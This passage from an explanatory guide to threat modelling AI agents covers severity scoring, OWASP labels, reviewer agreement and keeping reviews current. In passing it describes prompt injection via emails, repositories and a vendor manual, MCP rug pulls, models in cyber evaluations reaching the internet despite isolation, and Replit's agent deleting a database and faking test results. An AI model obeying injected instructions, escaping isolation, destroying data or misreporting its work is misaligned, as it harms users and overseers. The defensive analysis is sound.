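With the default multiplier and no effective countermeasures, the result is:

Uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.69

AIVSS score = (8.7 + 0.69) × 1.00 = 9.39, rounded to 9.4

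The agent's features raise F1's score by 0.7 points, which moves it from High to Critical (9.0 and above). Two of the choices behind this result are debatable, but F1 is still Critical if reviewers change either one. If they treat the payment system as a separate system that the attack also damages, the CVSS score is 9.2 and the AIVSS score is 9.6. If they decide that memory plays no part in F1 and set persistence to 0, the AIVSS score is 9.3.

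### What the agent factors add, and where they mislead

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it raises the scores of minor flaws most. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. This scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. They could reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or add human oversight.

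That advice doesn't help with F1. Its uplift is small, but the best fix is still to restrict what the agent can do, so the size of the uplift is no better than the label for choosing a fix.

The scores also cluster at the high end. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are Critical and the other three are High when scored without countermeasures. With the invoice agent's factor sum of 5.5, a flaw with a CVSS score of 3.5 reaches 7.0, the lowest High score, and one with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 5.4. A company could find that most of its list is urgent and would then have to choose what to fix first by possible loss, as in an attack tree.

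OWASP advises teams to compare severity bands, treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never average scores, because the steps on the scale are not equal. The formula still adds and multiplies such ratings, and it gives all ten factors the same weight. A separate OWASP table lists the factors that matter most for each risk, but the calculation doesn't use it. The project is also working on a method based on decision trees, which would avoid some of this arithmetic.

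F2 scores 0 on the identity factor because the invoice agent always uses the same service account, and OWASP reserves the higher values for agents that switch between identities. Yet that fixed account gives the agent access to every supplier's records, so the breadth of access has to be counted in the CVSS score or under tools.

The score after a repair depends on how the reviewers account for the fix. Suppose the payment tool now uses the finance register and passes its tests. If the reviewers count this as a strong countermeasure, F1 falls from 9.4 to 6.3, which is Medium. They could instead argue that the possible damage is now Low, because the agent can only make limited payments to real suppliers. The CVSS score is then 6.9, and the AIVSS score is 8.6, which is High. If the company refuses to release agents with High findings, the second method blocks the invoice agent and the first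 does not. The team should choose one method before it knows the result and record that choice next to the score.

OWASP recommends that a committee from security, privacy and engineering classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. High-risk agents need approval before they go into production. In a small company, two people could do this, one of whom understands payments. The company can use the score to choose who must approve the release, but the approvers need to know the attack path and the residual risk to judge whether the company can accept the result.

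### Are labels worth the effort?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues that the OWASP list gives security teams the language to explain why existing controls may be insufficient for agents. This can help when a team asks for funding. For example, if nine of a company's twenty agents have a finding under ASI06, the head of security can request money for one shared memory component with proper checks instead of nine separate repairs.

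Labels also make it easier to reuse earlier findings and fixes. OWASP writes that organisations that record recurring flaws and their fixes find similar risks faster and score them more consistently. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a developer fixing a memory flaw can look up how earlier ones were fixed.

The objection is that a category of risk cannot determine a fix. Infosecurity Magazine praises the list for describing agent behaviour instead of particular implementations, which should keep it useful as the technology changes. But a fix has to change a particular implementation, and a category that applies to every company's agents is too general to show that a specific payment tool should stop accepting account numbers.

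A greater danger is that people treat filling in the table as the goal. Suppose a manager wants a satisfactory answer for all ten entries before the invoice agent goes live. The team could truthfully write "human approval in place" for ASI09 and "memory monitoring enabled" for ASI06. Both rows would look complete while F3 and F4 remained unfixed. The manager would be at fault, and people can fill in any checklist carelessly, but the ten fixed rows make it easy, and a shorter list of actual flaws would look less reassuring.

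The four findings have six labels in total, so a chart that counts secondary labels shows more problems than exist. A rise in ASI06 findings may mean that memory flaws have become more common, or only that the company reviewed more agents with memory that quarter. Trend reports should count only primary labels and give the number of agents reviewed.

The arguments for and against labelling rest mostly on reasoning and examples. A company could test part of them by giving the same findings to two groups of developers, one with labels and one without, and checking which group's fixes stop the attack. In the meantime, labelling a well-described finding takes only a few minutes, so it is worth doing at a company with many agents. At a company with a single agent and four findings, labels hardly help with searching or spotting trends, and the time would be better spent on the tests.

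## Do different reviewers reach the same findings and labels?

A company can use labels to search and count its findings only if its reviewers apply them in the same way. Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, examine the design of the invoice agent separately. They could disagree about:

- the findings: Anna notices F2, the service account that opens every supplier's records, and Ben doesn't;
- the labels: both notice F3, the unchecked memory, but Anna files it under ASI06 and Ben under ASI01;
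- the severity: both file F1, the email text that can trigger a payment, under ASI01, but Anna rates it Critical and Ben rates it High.

If Ben had worked alone, F2 would have gone into production. A different label does less harm than a missed flaw, but it distorts the company's statistics and can lead a developer to the wrong advice. A different severity changes what the company fixes first. Reviewers can agree well on findings, labels or severity and badly on another of the three, so a company has to measure agreement on each separately.

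### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement on findings is the overlap, the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct ones. If Anna reports 10 findings, Ben reports 8 and they share 6, there are 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 distinct findings and the overlap is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50. Before comparing the lists, the team should write down its rule for when two findings count as the same, because "nothing checks the bank account" and "email text can cause a payment" might be one flaw or two.

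The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws both reviewers missed. Ben found 6 of the 10 flaws Anna found, which suggests that he finds about 60 per cent of the flaws. If his 8 findings are 60 per cent of the total, there are about 13 flaws (8 ÷ 0.6), one more than the two have found together. This assumes that they worked independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both relied on a threat list with the same gap, the true number is higher.

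For labels, a common measure of inter-rater agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose Anna and Ben each decide whether ASI01 applies to 40 findings:

| | Ben: ASI01 | Ben: not ASI01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: ASI01** | 12 | 8 |
| **Anna: not ASI01** | 4 | 16 |

Anna and Ben agree on 28 of the 40 findings, a proportion of 0.70. But Anna applies the label to half of the findings and Ben to 40 per cent. If they applied it at random at those rates, both would apply it in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of cases and neither would in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so they would agree half of the time by chance.

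Kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Anna and Ben's kappa was 0.40, but this figure is imprecise because it is based on only 40 findings. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.68. A company with four findings would learn nothing from kappa and should discuss each difference instead.

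Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare labels. If Anna gives ASI07 to two of the 40 findings and Ben gives it to two others, they agree on 36 findings, or 90 per cent. Kappa is −0.05, because they never gave the label to the same finding.

### Ten teams with the same method

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) measured how well people find threats with STRIDE. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science analysed a newspaper publisher's online system. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams. They had lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of checklists for each threat category. The teams spent 25 hours on average.

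On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct (its precision), but a team found only 36 per cent of the threats that applied (its recall). In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, with average precision of 76 per cent and recall of 31 per cent.

The ten teams found between 8 and 53 correct threats each. They had chosen which part of the system to analyse, which might seem to explain the range, but teams that chose the same part also differed:

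| Part of the system | Correct threats found by each team |
|---|---|
| Journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 |
| Consumers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 |
| Whole system | 13, 15, 22 |

The team with 53 threats had the smallest diagram, with seven elements. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. Two teams made extra assumptions, one that storage was unlimited and the other that the data store also served other systems. Such assumptions change which threats apply, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 15 and 53.

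Scandariato and colleagues did not measure the overlap between teams. If two teams each found a random 36 per cent of the threats, they would share 13 per cent and find 59 per cent between them, an overlap of only 0.22. The assumption of randomness has some support, because the researchers saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting in the two categories with the most missed threats, information disclosure and denial of service. They had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students.

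Judging a threat that someone else has found seems to be much easier. Scandariato and Wuyts separately checked the 260 threats the ten teams reported and disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent. If each accepted about 81 per cent of the threats, kappa is about 0.87. They had agreed beforehand which entries in the catalogue applied, which gave them an advantage. If a company's second reviewer only checks the first reviewer's list, the two reviewers could still agree closely while both missing most of the flaws.

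The participants were students, and experienced reviewers might do better. But Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling, less than these students had.

Reviewers may also disagree because they use different techniques. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who left risk until last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. If Anna used one technique and Ben the other, a low overlap between their findings would be weak evidence about the skill of either.

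### Does a shared diagram help?

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students two similar Java applications to analyse, a week apart. Each student had the source code and a written description both times, but a data flow diagram only once. The six tasks included listing the services that one service connects to and checking whether those connections are encrypted.

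Students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time, 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without. The diagram helped most with listing connections, where the average score doubled, and hardly at all with naming the service that handles authorisation, which students could guess from its name.

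The experiment measured correct answers, not agreement. Reviewers who all give the right answer also agree with each other, but reviewers who rely on a wrong diagram may agree on a wrong answer. The diagrams in this experiment were unusually good because a tool had extracted them from the source code and added notes on security features. A diagram drawn from memory before the code exists could be less helpful.

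Students found it harder to prove their answers. Their evidence scores, given for pointing to the right piece of code, were low both with the diagram (2.71 out of 9) and without it (3.08). Each element in the diagrams linked to the code behind it, and students who used the links for most tasks scored about four times as high on evidence as those who used them less. Students chose whether to use the links, so the more careful ones may have both used them more and given better evidence.

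Schneider and colleagues point out that their diagrams also cannot explicitly show a missing feature, which matters because design reviewers look for missing controls. The invoice agent's diagram can show an arrow from the agent to the finance employee, but not that the approval screen lacks the source payment data (F4). According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, Mbaka and colleagues (2025) found that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than a diagram for judging whether a STRIDE analysis is complete. Reviewers should therefore all get the same text as well as the same diagram.

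The students in these experiments analysed a publishing platform and two web applications, not agents. The comparison of three methods on an email-processing system is closer to an agent review, but one group of researchers did all the work, and they acknowledge that their own interpretation may have influenced how they matched threats to OWASP's categories. Agent reviews could well produce more disagreement than these experiments did, since reviewers also have to interpret prompts, memory rules and overlapping threat categories, but the experiments didn't test this.

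### Amazon Q and Replit under different labels

Labels diverge easily, even across OWASP's own publications. Version 1.1 of its threat guide and the announcement of the agentic Top 10 came out together, and both discuss two well-known incidents with coding agents.

In the first case, an attacker added an instruction to the code repository of Amazon's Q agent that told the agent to wipe the user's computer to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the change, which affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The instruction did not work as the attacker intended. In the second case, Replit's agent deleted a production database. The agent had also invented a fake database and produced false test results that hid the failure.

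| Incident | OWASP's threat guide | Sotiropoulos and colleagues' announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Supply chain (T17) | Tool misuse (ASI02) |
| Replit | Supply chain (T17) | Rogue agents (ASI10) |

There are two supply chain incidents under the first set of labels and none under the second, even though Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the updated guide as "synchronised" with the Top 10.

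Both labels fit the Amazon Q attack because they describe different stages of it. The attacker got in through the supply chain, and the harm would have come from the agent misusing its ability to delete files. If the company used only one label, it would record only one of those stages.

The Replit labels are harder to reconcile. OWASP's description of supply chain attacks begins with adversaries who compromise a component, and nobody did that here. OWASP attributes the failure to poor separation of test and production systems, unsandboxed tools and unvalidated prompts. "Rogue agents" fits the agent's false reports better, but a developer who looked up that entry might not think of separating test from production.

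The threat guide's definitions overlap too. OWASP mentions agent hijacking, in which an agent reads manipulated data and then acts on it, under both tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6). In one of its tool misuse scenarios, an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, which is also the definition of memory poisoning (T1). Two careful reviewers could therefore label F3 differently and each cite OWASP in support.

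The company still needs one primary label to count findings or assign them to teams. The previous section's rule labels a finding by its missing control, so Amazon Q goes under supply chain (ASI04) because no check stopped the malicious change before publication. For Replit, the missing separation suggests excessive rights, which could mean ASI02 or identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). The rule leads to a different answer from both of OWASP's and still leaves a choice. The team could settle that choice with a written example, such as "an account that can reach systems it does not need goes under ASI03", which would also cover F2.

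These two incidents show that knowledgeable people can label the same event differently, but not how often they do. To find out, a company would have to give several reviewers the same set of findings and calculate kappa for each label.

### Do reviewers give the same severity?

There is better data on severity, because many people use CVSS, the scoring system that AIVSS builds on. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS to rate four vulnerabilities each from a set of eight. The participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. The study used version 3.1, which is older than the version 4.0 used above to score F1.

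The researchers focused on three parts of the score that experts had called contentious. Attack vector is how close an attacker has to get, from anywhere on a network to physical contact. User interaction is whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part. Scope is whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's area of authority.

| Question | Approximate split of the answers | Finn's coefficient |
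|---|---|---|
| Attack vector for a flaw in Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector for a flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Attack vector for intercepted traffic | 60% network, 30% adjacent network | 0.75 |
| User interaction when a victim has to click a prepared link | 76% required | 0.25 |
| User interaction when malicious code waits on a page the victim visits | 58% required | 0.02 |
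| Scope, for five vulnerabilities | 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the variance of the answers with the variance that random answers would have. Attack vector has four ordered values, so random answers have a variance of 1.25. In the Chrome case, the answers split 70–30 between values two steps apart. Their variance is 0.84, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.84 ÷ 1.25 = 0.33. The same split between neighbouring values would give 0.83. This is why the intercepted traffic case scores much higher than the others, although its raters were also clearly divided. A company that reports an agreement figure should show the raters' answers next to it.

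Some disagreements came from the wording of the rules. The CVSS documentation counts a visit to an infected page as user interaction, but 42 per cent of raters did not choose that answer. The Scope metric confused people most, and one participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses".

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again. Of these, 68 per cent changed the severity of at least one, and 51 of the 118 severities (43 per cent) changed overall. Anna and Ben would therefore be likely to disagree sometimes even if they thought alike, because either might rate the same vulnerability differently a second time.

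People who had used CVSS for longer did not give more correct answers, and neither did those who rated their knowledge of the documentation more highly. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, as did those who knew how it resolves difficult cases. Attending an official course made no measurable difference, but at most 13 of the 196 participants had taken the course for either of the two latest versions, so this is weak evidence against training. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

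### What the CVSS results mean for agent findings

CVSS 4.0 no longer has a separate scope question, but raters still have to decide whether a flaw damages a second system. For F1, that decision changed the AIVSS score from 9.4 to 9.6. Reviewers of the invoice agent could also disagree about user interaction. If an employee approves a fraudulent payment because the screen gives no reason to doubt it, one reviewer may count the click as user interaction while another treats it as part of the agent's normal operation.

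Many architecture findings resemble what Wunder and colleagues call security deficiencies, which are missing protections that make an attack easier but don't allow one on their own. One example in the study was a website without a setting that makes attacks with malicious scripts harder. Its severity ratings varied the most of the eight cases, and only 12 of 27 people gave it the same severity when they rated it again nine months later. Some participants argued that it was not a vulnerability at all. Reviewers would have the same argument about the invoice agent if its logs didn't record which email led to a payment, because this gap would make fraud harder to trace but wouldn't let anyone steal money.

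One participant admitted choosing an unrealistic attack vector to bring the score down to Low, the rating they thought was right. Reviewers can do the same with AIVSS, which adds ten more judgements. Disagreements about these change the final score more when the CVSS score is low. If two reviewers' factor sums differ by 2 points, their scores for F1 differ by only about 0.25, because its CVSS score of 8.7 leaves little room for an increase. Their scores for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 would differ by about 1.5 points, which can be enough to move it into another severity band.

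The study may overstate the disagreement in companies' final scores, because participants rated alone, whereas at work 55 per cent of them always or often had colleagues review their scores. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, partly for telling other people how serious a problem is.

### What might make reviews more consistent?

Six practices could reduce these differences. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

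| Practice | At the invoice agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed system description | Every reviewer gets the same diagram, tool list, permissions and picture of the approval screen | Tested for correct answers, inferred for agreement |
| Required questions | Everyone answers "Who can write to memory?" and "What can this account open?" | Only recommended |
| Decision rules with examples | A page of difficult cases with the agreed label and severity | Inferred |
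| Independent double review | Two people write separate lists and then compare them | Inferred |
| Calibration sessions | Reviewers label the same old findings and discuss the differences | Inferred |
| Shared register | Reviewers can look up how colleagues handled similar flaws | Only recommended |

The fixed description has the best support, which comes from the diagram experiment. One reason to include more than a diagram is that participants in the CVSS study commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact, such as which data was at risk. If one reviewer knows that the payment tool has a 10,000-euro threshold and another doesn't, their ratings will differ for a reason unrelated to judgement.

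The developers who rated the three threat-modelling methods asked for templates, but the STRIDE teams had detailed checklists and still missed almost two thirds of the threats. A short set of questions that everyone must answer in writing might work better than a long catalogue whose entries people skip when tired, though none of these studies compared the two.

People who consulted the CVSS documentation rated more accurately, which supports using decision rules. But people who read manuals may be more careful in general, so the documentation may explain only part of the difference. The rules also have to be easy to find. CVSS guidance on difficult cases is spread over three documents, and about 30 per cent of participants had never read any of it.

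Double review can find more threats. If each STRIDE team independently finds 36 per cent of the threats, two teams together find 59 per cent (1 − 0.64²) and three find 74 per cent. The combined list also contains every team's false alarms, and the work takes two or three times as long. The benefit disappears if the second reviewer starts by reading the first one's list. For the invoice agent, a sensible compromise would be for two people to spend an hour each writing down findings alone before they begin the full review together.

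Wunder and colleagues used calibration when sorting their participants' comments into categories. One researcher drafted the categories, and a colleague helped turn them into a codebook. Both then sorted the same 40 comments, discussed where they differed, revised the codebook and separately sorted the full set of 311. Kappa exceeded 0.75 for 11 of the 21 categories and 0.4 for another 7. The other three were catch-all categories for unclear comments. The result shows that people can reach good agreement this way, but it does not show how much the discussion contributed, because they did not publish a kappa from before it. A company could copy the procedure with old findings and threat-list labels, and measure kappa before and after the discussion.

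A shared register should at least stop a team from labelling the same flaw differently every quarter, but it can also spread mistakes. About half of the CVSS users said that when they were unsure, they searched the internet or looked up how similar problems were rated. Some complained that the US National Vulnerability Database, the main public reference, does not follow the CVSS rules strictly. If the first memory flaw in a company's register has the wrong label, later reviewers may copy it and all agree on the wrong answer. Each entry should therefore include the reason for its label, and someone should correct old entries when a rule changes.

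### Reviews assisted by language models

A language model can draft a review in minutes, so companies will be tempted to use one as the first or second reviewer. Software gives the model a description of the system and entries from threat lists. The model identifies components and data flows, proposes and labels threats for each one, and suggests fixes. A person then decides what to keep.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues mention a concept of this kind by Jedrzejewski and colleagues (2025), in which a model retrieves relevant documents and uses them to create and update a threat model. They also suggest extracting data flow diagrams automatically from source code, as in Schneider and colleagues' experiment. That would give every reviewer, human or not, the same starting point. But this requires code, and the most useful time to find F1 is before anyone connects the mailbox to the payment tool.

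Automated tools are likely to list threats that do not apply to the system. A Microsoft prototype generated a very long list of threats from a STRIDE diagram, and users had to remove the irrelevant ones. Microsoft later replaced it with a tool that only matched diagram elements to threat categories. A language model can take a system's description into account and might produce a shorter list, but it can also make an irrelevant threat sound convincing.

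Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues leave such assistants to future research and give no accuracy figures. A company can measure accuracy itself by running the assistant on systems its experts have already reviewed, without showing it their findings. Suppose the experts confirmed 20 flaws and the assistant reports 30, of which 15 match. If the experts check the other 15 and find that 3 are real flaws they had overlooked, the assistant's precision is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 and its recall is 18 ÷ 23 = 0.78. The experts' own recall is 20 ÷ 23 = 0.87. Neither recall figure counts flaws that the experts and the assistant both missed.

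The company should repeat each run, because a model's answers vary. If the assistant finds F4 in two runs out of five, a reviewer who runs it once will probably not see the flaw. Five independent runs would all miss it only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), but they would also produce more false alarms to remove. People changed 43 per cent of their severity ratings in the CVSS study, so variation alone is not a reason to prefer them. Developers can often make a model's output more repeatable through its settings, but this only makes the reviewer more likely to get the same list each time, including the same gaps.

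Those shared gaps are the more serious risk. The students' mistakes seemed scattered, so a second team would probably have found some of what the first one missed. Repeated runs of one model with the same prompt and diagram are less independent. If the diagram leaves out the library that opens PDFs, every run may miss a flaw in it, and the runs could have an overlap of 1.0 with that flaw still in the design. Anna and Ben also lose much of their independence if they both start from the same assistant's draft. Their overlap will rise, and the estimate of what they both missed will fall, without either having found anything new.

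An assistant that reads documents from outside the company can be manipulated by them, which is a weakness it is supposed to look for. For example, a vendor's manual could contain hidden instructions to report no problems with the vendor's product.

It is safest for people to write down their own findings before they open the assistant's list. They can then use the assistant to look for additional flaws, and check each suggestion against the design. To test what the assistant misses, the company can remove a control from a copy of a design it knows well and check whether the assistant reports the flaw. For example, it could let the payment tool accept any account number. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

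## Does a review made before deployment stay valid?

A review covers only the design that the reviewers examined. Suppose the invoice agent goes live in March with all four fixes in place. By October the developers may have switched to another language model, connected a new tool and widened the agent's permissions. Practitioners disagree about how much reviewers can settle before deployment, and so about whether to spend more time on the design or on monitoring the agent as it runs.

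### The case for settling it in the design

Some changes are easy only before anyone builds the system. Replacing the payment tool's account-number field with a supplier ID means editing one line of a specification if the tool hasn't been built yet. Once the tool has been in use for six months, the developers would have to change the tool, the approval screen and every program that calls the tool, and someone would have to check the account numbers already in the agent's memory.

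Monitoring can also come too late, because the money may already be gone if an alert arrives ten minutes after a fraudulent payment. An alert may also never arrive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only when it first goes into use. An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits the agent's rights, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. They would be more useful if the company designed narrower identities.

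A control built into the design can also keep working when other parts of the system change. The payment tool rejects false account numbers whichever model the system uses, but an injection filter that the developers tested with last year's model needs testing again. The agencies give no figures on the cost of late fixes, so the claim that early fixes are cheaper is based on reasoning like this.

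### The case that a diagram shows only intentions

A diagram shows what the designers intended the agent to access. *Agentic AI Threats* (2026), an article by the security vendor Obsidian Security, contrasts this with effective authority, meaning what the agent's credentials actually allow in each connected application. A connector set to "read access" may have administrator rights because it inherits the role of the person who built the agent. In the article's example, an agent meant only to summarise sales opportunities can also read contracts, pricing rules and employee pay data.

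Such a diagram is already wrong on the day of approval. A diagram that is correct that day can become wrong later, even if nobody changes the agent. For example, the agent's creator may move to a job with wider access, and the connector then inherits the new rights.

Isolation is another property that a diagram cannot prove. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations reached outside systems despite controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that test environments the company believed to be offline had internet access, and that checking access beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal this sooner. Both reports concern tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often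 isolation fails for ordinary office agents. Still, a reviewer who reads "no internet access" in a design document should ask whether anyone has recently tested this by trying to connect.

### How often do tools change after approval?

Some agent software is updated so often that a reviewed component could change within a day. Of the 53 open-source projects OWASP tracks, seven release updates at least daily, according to OWASP figures reported by Help Net Security. The fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours, or about 270 in 90 days. A company doesn't have to install each release, and a release may only correct a spelling mistake, so these figures don't measure how often a reviewed component changes in ways that affect security.

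*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1 per cent. A modification can be as small as a reworded description, but even that is worth reviewing because the agent's model reads the description when it chooses a tool. The share of remote servers that still worked also fell, from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth.

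Someone who watches only the public registry, a directory of available servers, can miss a change in what a tool does. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared the descriptions, packages and network addresses in 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers. It couldn't compare tool definitions, because the registry doesn't keep versions of those.

Attackers can exploit this gap by publishing a harmless tool and changing it once people trust it, which security researchers call a rug pull. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. The malicious Postmark server followed this pattern. Help Net Security reports that it had fifteen clean versions before the harmful one, so a review of any earlier version would have correctly found no malicious code.

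For software that the company installs itself, developers can keep a design review valid by pinning each component to a fixed version and updating it only after a check. A company that had stayed on one of the clean Postmark versions would not have run the malicious one. Pinning delays security fixes, though, and it doesn't work for a server that an outside provider runs, because the provider decides which code handles each request.

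### Agents that no reviewer has examined

A review cannot cover an agent that nobody submitted for review. Obsidian Security claims that one enterprise discovered 377 Microsoft Copilot agents during a security assessment, none of which appeared in any architecture diagram or had been through threat modelling. The article, which also invites readers to request such an assessment, doesn't name the enterprise or explain how the agents were counted. It also doesn't say what the agents could do. Many may have answered questions from a single document, while a few may have had access to customer records.

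A larger survey points the same way. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 82 per cent of organisations had discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about. That wording could include fairly simple automation. According to TechIntelPro, Token Security, another vendor, commissioned the survey, which collected 418 responses online in January 2026.

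In the same survey, 68 per cent said they had high visibility into their agents. If both figures refer to the same respondents, at least 50 per cent of them (68 + 82 − 100) reported high visibility and had also found an unknown agent. The Alliance treats this as misplaced confidence, but some of those respondents may have felt confident because they had just searched thoroughly.

By contrast, participants in an independent study of 27 critical infrastructure organisations, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), described unapproved use of AI chatbots as widespread but reported no evidence of unapproved agents. Such organisations may control their computers more strictly than most companies do, and participants could report only what they had noticed.

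Agents can be hard to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that doesn't use AI. For example, a home-made script that sends invoices to a language model starts the same processes and opens the same kind of connection as one that sends them to an ordinary accounting service. A detector has to identify both the remote service and the software to tell them apart. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI against their organisation's policies, but that figure covers all AI use, not just agents.

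The evidence therefore supports looking for unregistered agents, but not any particular estimate of how many a company will find. OWASP's maturity model for governing agents, as described by VPN Central, also starts with discovering AI that staff use without approval.

### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

The Five Eyes guidance includes measures for both the design and the running agent. The table groups the ones closest to an architecture review.

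| Subject | Before deployment | While the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Give each agent its own identity and only the rights its task needs | Check authority for every request and audit changes in rights |
| Inventory | Enter approved agents in a registry and refuse access to all others | Compare the registry with the agents that are running |
| Tools | Allow only approved tools and versions | Verify regularly that they are still secure |
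| Threats | Model them with current lists, such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS | Update the risk model and carry out penetration tests and red teaming |
| Human approval | Have designers or operators decide which actions need it | Give priority to cases where a person refused an action or a safeguard intervened |
| Autonomy | Start with low-risk tasks and limited access | Extend or withdraw autonomy as results come in |

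The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once. In one scenario, a support agent gets broad access when it starts up and keeps it after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the software checked permissions at every call, the company could withdraw the access while the agent was running.

The hardest recommendation for the invoice agent to meet is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agent would not qualify because it has access to contracts and payments. A company following the advice on gradual deployment could launch the agent without the payment tool and later allow small automatic payments, but even those might exceed what the agencies consider low risk.

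The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners neither rank these measures nor report tests of how well they work. They acknowledge that monitoring is difficult in practice because agents can act faster than people can follow and produce long, repetitive logs. A small team will get more from its logs if it knows what it needs to learn from them.

### How to keep a review current

Those questions can come from the review itself. Each approval depends on assumptions about the agent, and developers can write many of them as checks that software runs automatically. For the invoice agent they might be:

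| Assumption in the review | Check | When |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool refuses account numbers from the agent | Send one to a test copy of the tool | Daily and after every update |
| A credential opens only one supplier's records | Use it to request another supplier's contract | Daily |
| The agent has only the approved tools | Compare each tool's definition with the approved copy | Before each session |
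| Memory contains only permitted fields | Search the stored notes for anything else | Every night |
| Data leaves only in emails to the supplier concerned | Compare recipients and outgoing connections with the permitted ones | Continuously |

The first two repeat tests that closed F1 and F2, so they need little extra work.

The checks cover only agents the company knows about, so its inventory should list each agent's owner, service account, model, tools, memory sources, links to other agents and last review date. Obsidian Security suggests also recording who can start the agent and whether its creator's account is still active, because an agent can keep running on the credentials of someone who has left. The company can find missing agents by comparing the inventory with its service accounts and its bills from AI providers.

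**Logs.** Three months of logs showing that the invoice agent opened only the right contracts would not prove that it cannot open the others. Only the daily attempt to open one can test that. Logs are more useful for finding behaviour that nobody thought to test. Obsidian suggests rechecking an agent's authority when it calls a tool for the first time or suddenly reads large numbers of records. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, as the Five Eyes agencies also recommend.

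The company also has to decide what happens when a check fails. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38 per cent of respondents said that an action beyond an agent's scope requires human approval, 24 per cent said it must be logged, and only 11 per cent said they block it automatically. Logging alone would not stop a payment from going through.

Some changes require a person to review the design again. Reviewers can use the type of change to decide which part of the design to examine, so they don't have to start from the beginning each time.

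| Change | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| New tool | What it can read, send and change, alone and together with the existing tools |
| Wider permission | The largest loss that a misled agent could now cause |
| New model | Any rating or test result that depended on how the old model behaved |
| New memory source | Who can write to it, and how long false content could stay there |
| New link to another agent | Whose authority each agent uses, and which messages it accepts without checking |

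A new version number alone shouldn't trigger a new review, because a project with three releases a day would then need three reviews a day. The software can compare tool definitions, permissions and network destinations after each update, and alert a reviewer only if one of them has changed.

An approval should also expire on a fixed date, in case a change goes unnoticed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the tools that changed most often in the past misses descriptions that need checking again. It proposes tying each approval to the exact content the reviewer saw and also checking everything periodically. Obsidian recommends repeating threat modelling at least every quarter. Neither source shows that one interval prevents more harm than another.

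### Which of these steps has a measured effect?

Most of this programme is advice. Measurements show that tools change, which is a reason to have triggers and expiry dates, but they don't show that companies that use them suffer fewer attacks. These sources also report no measured effect for the inventory or the logs.

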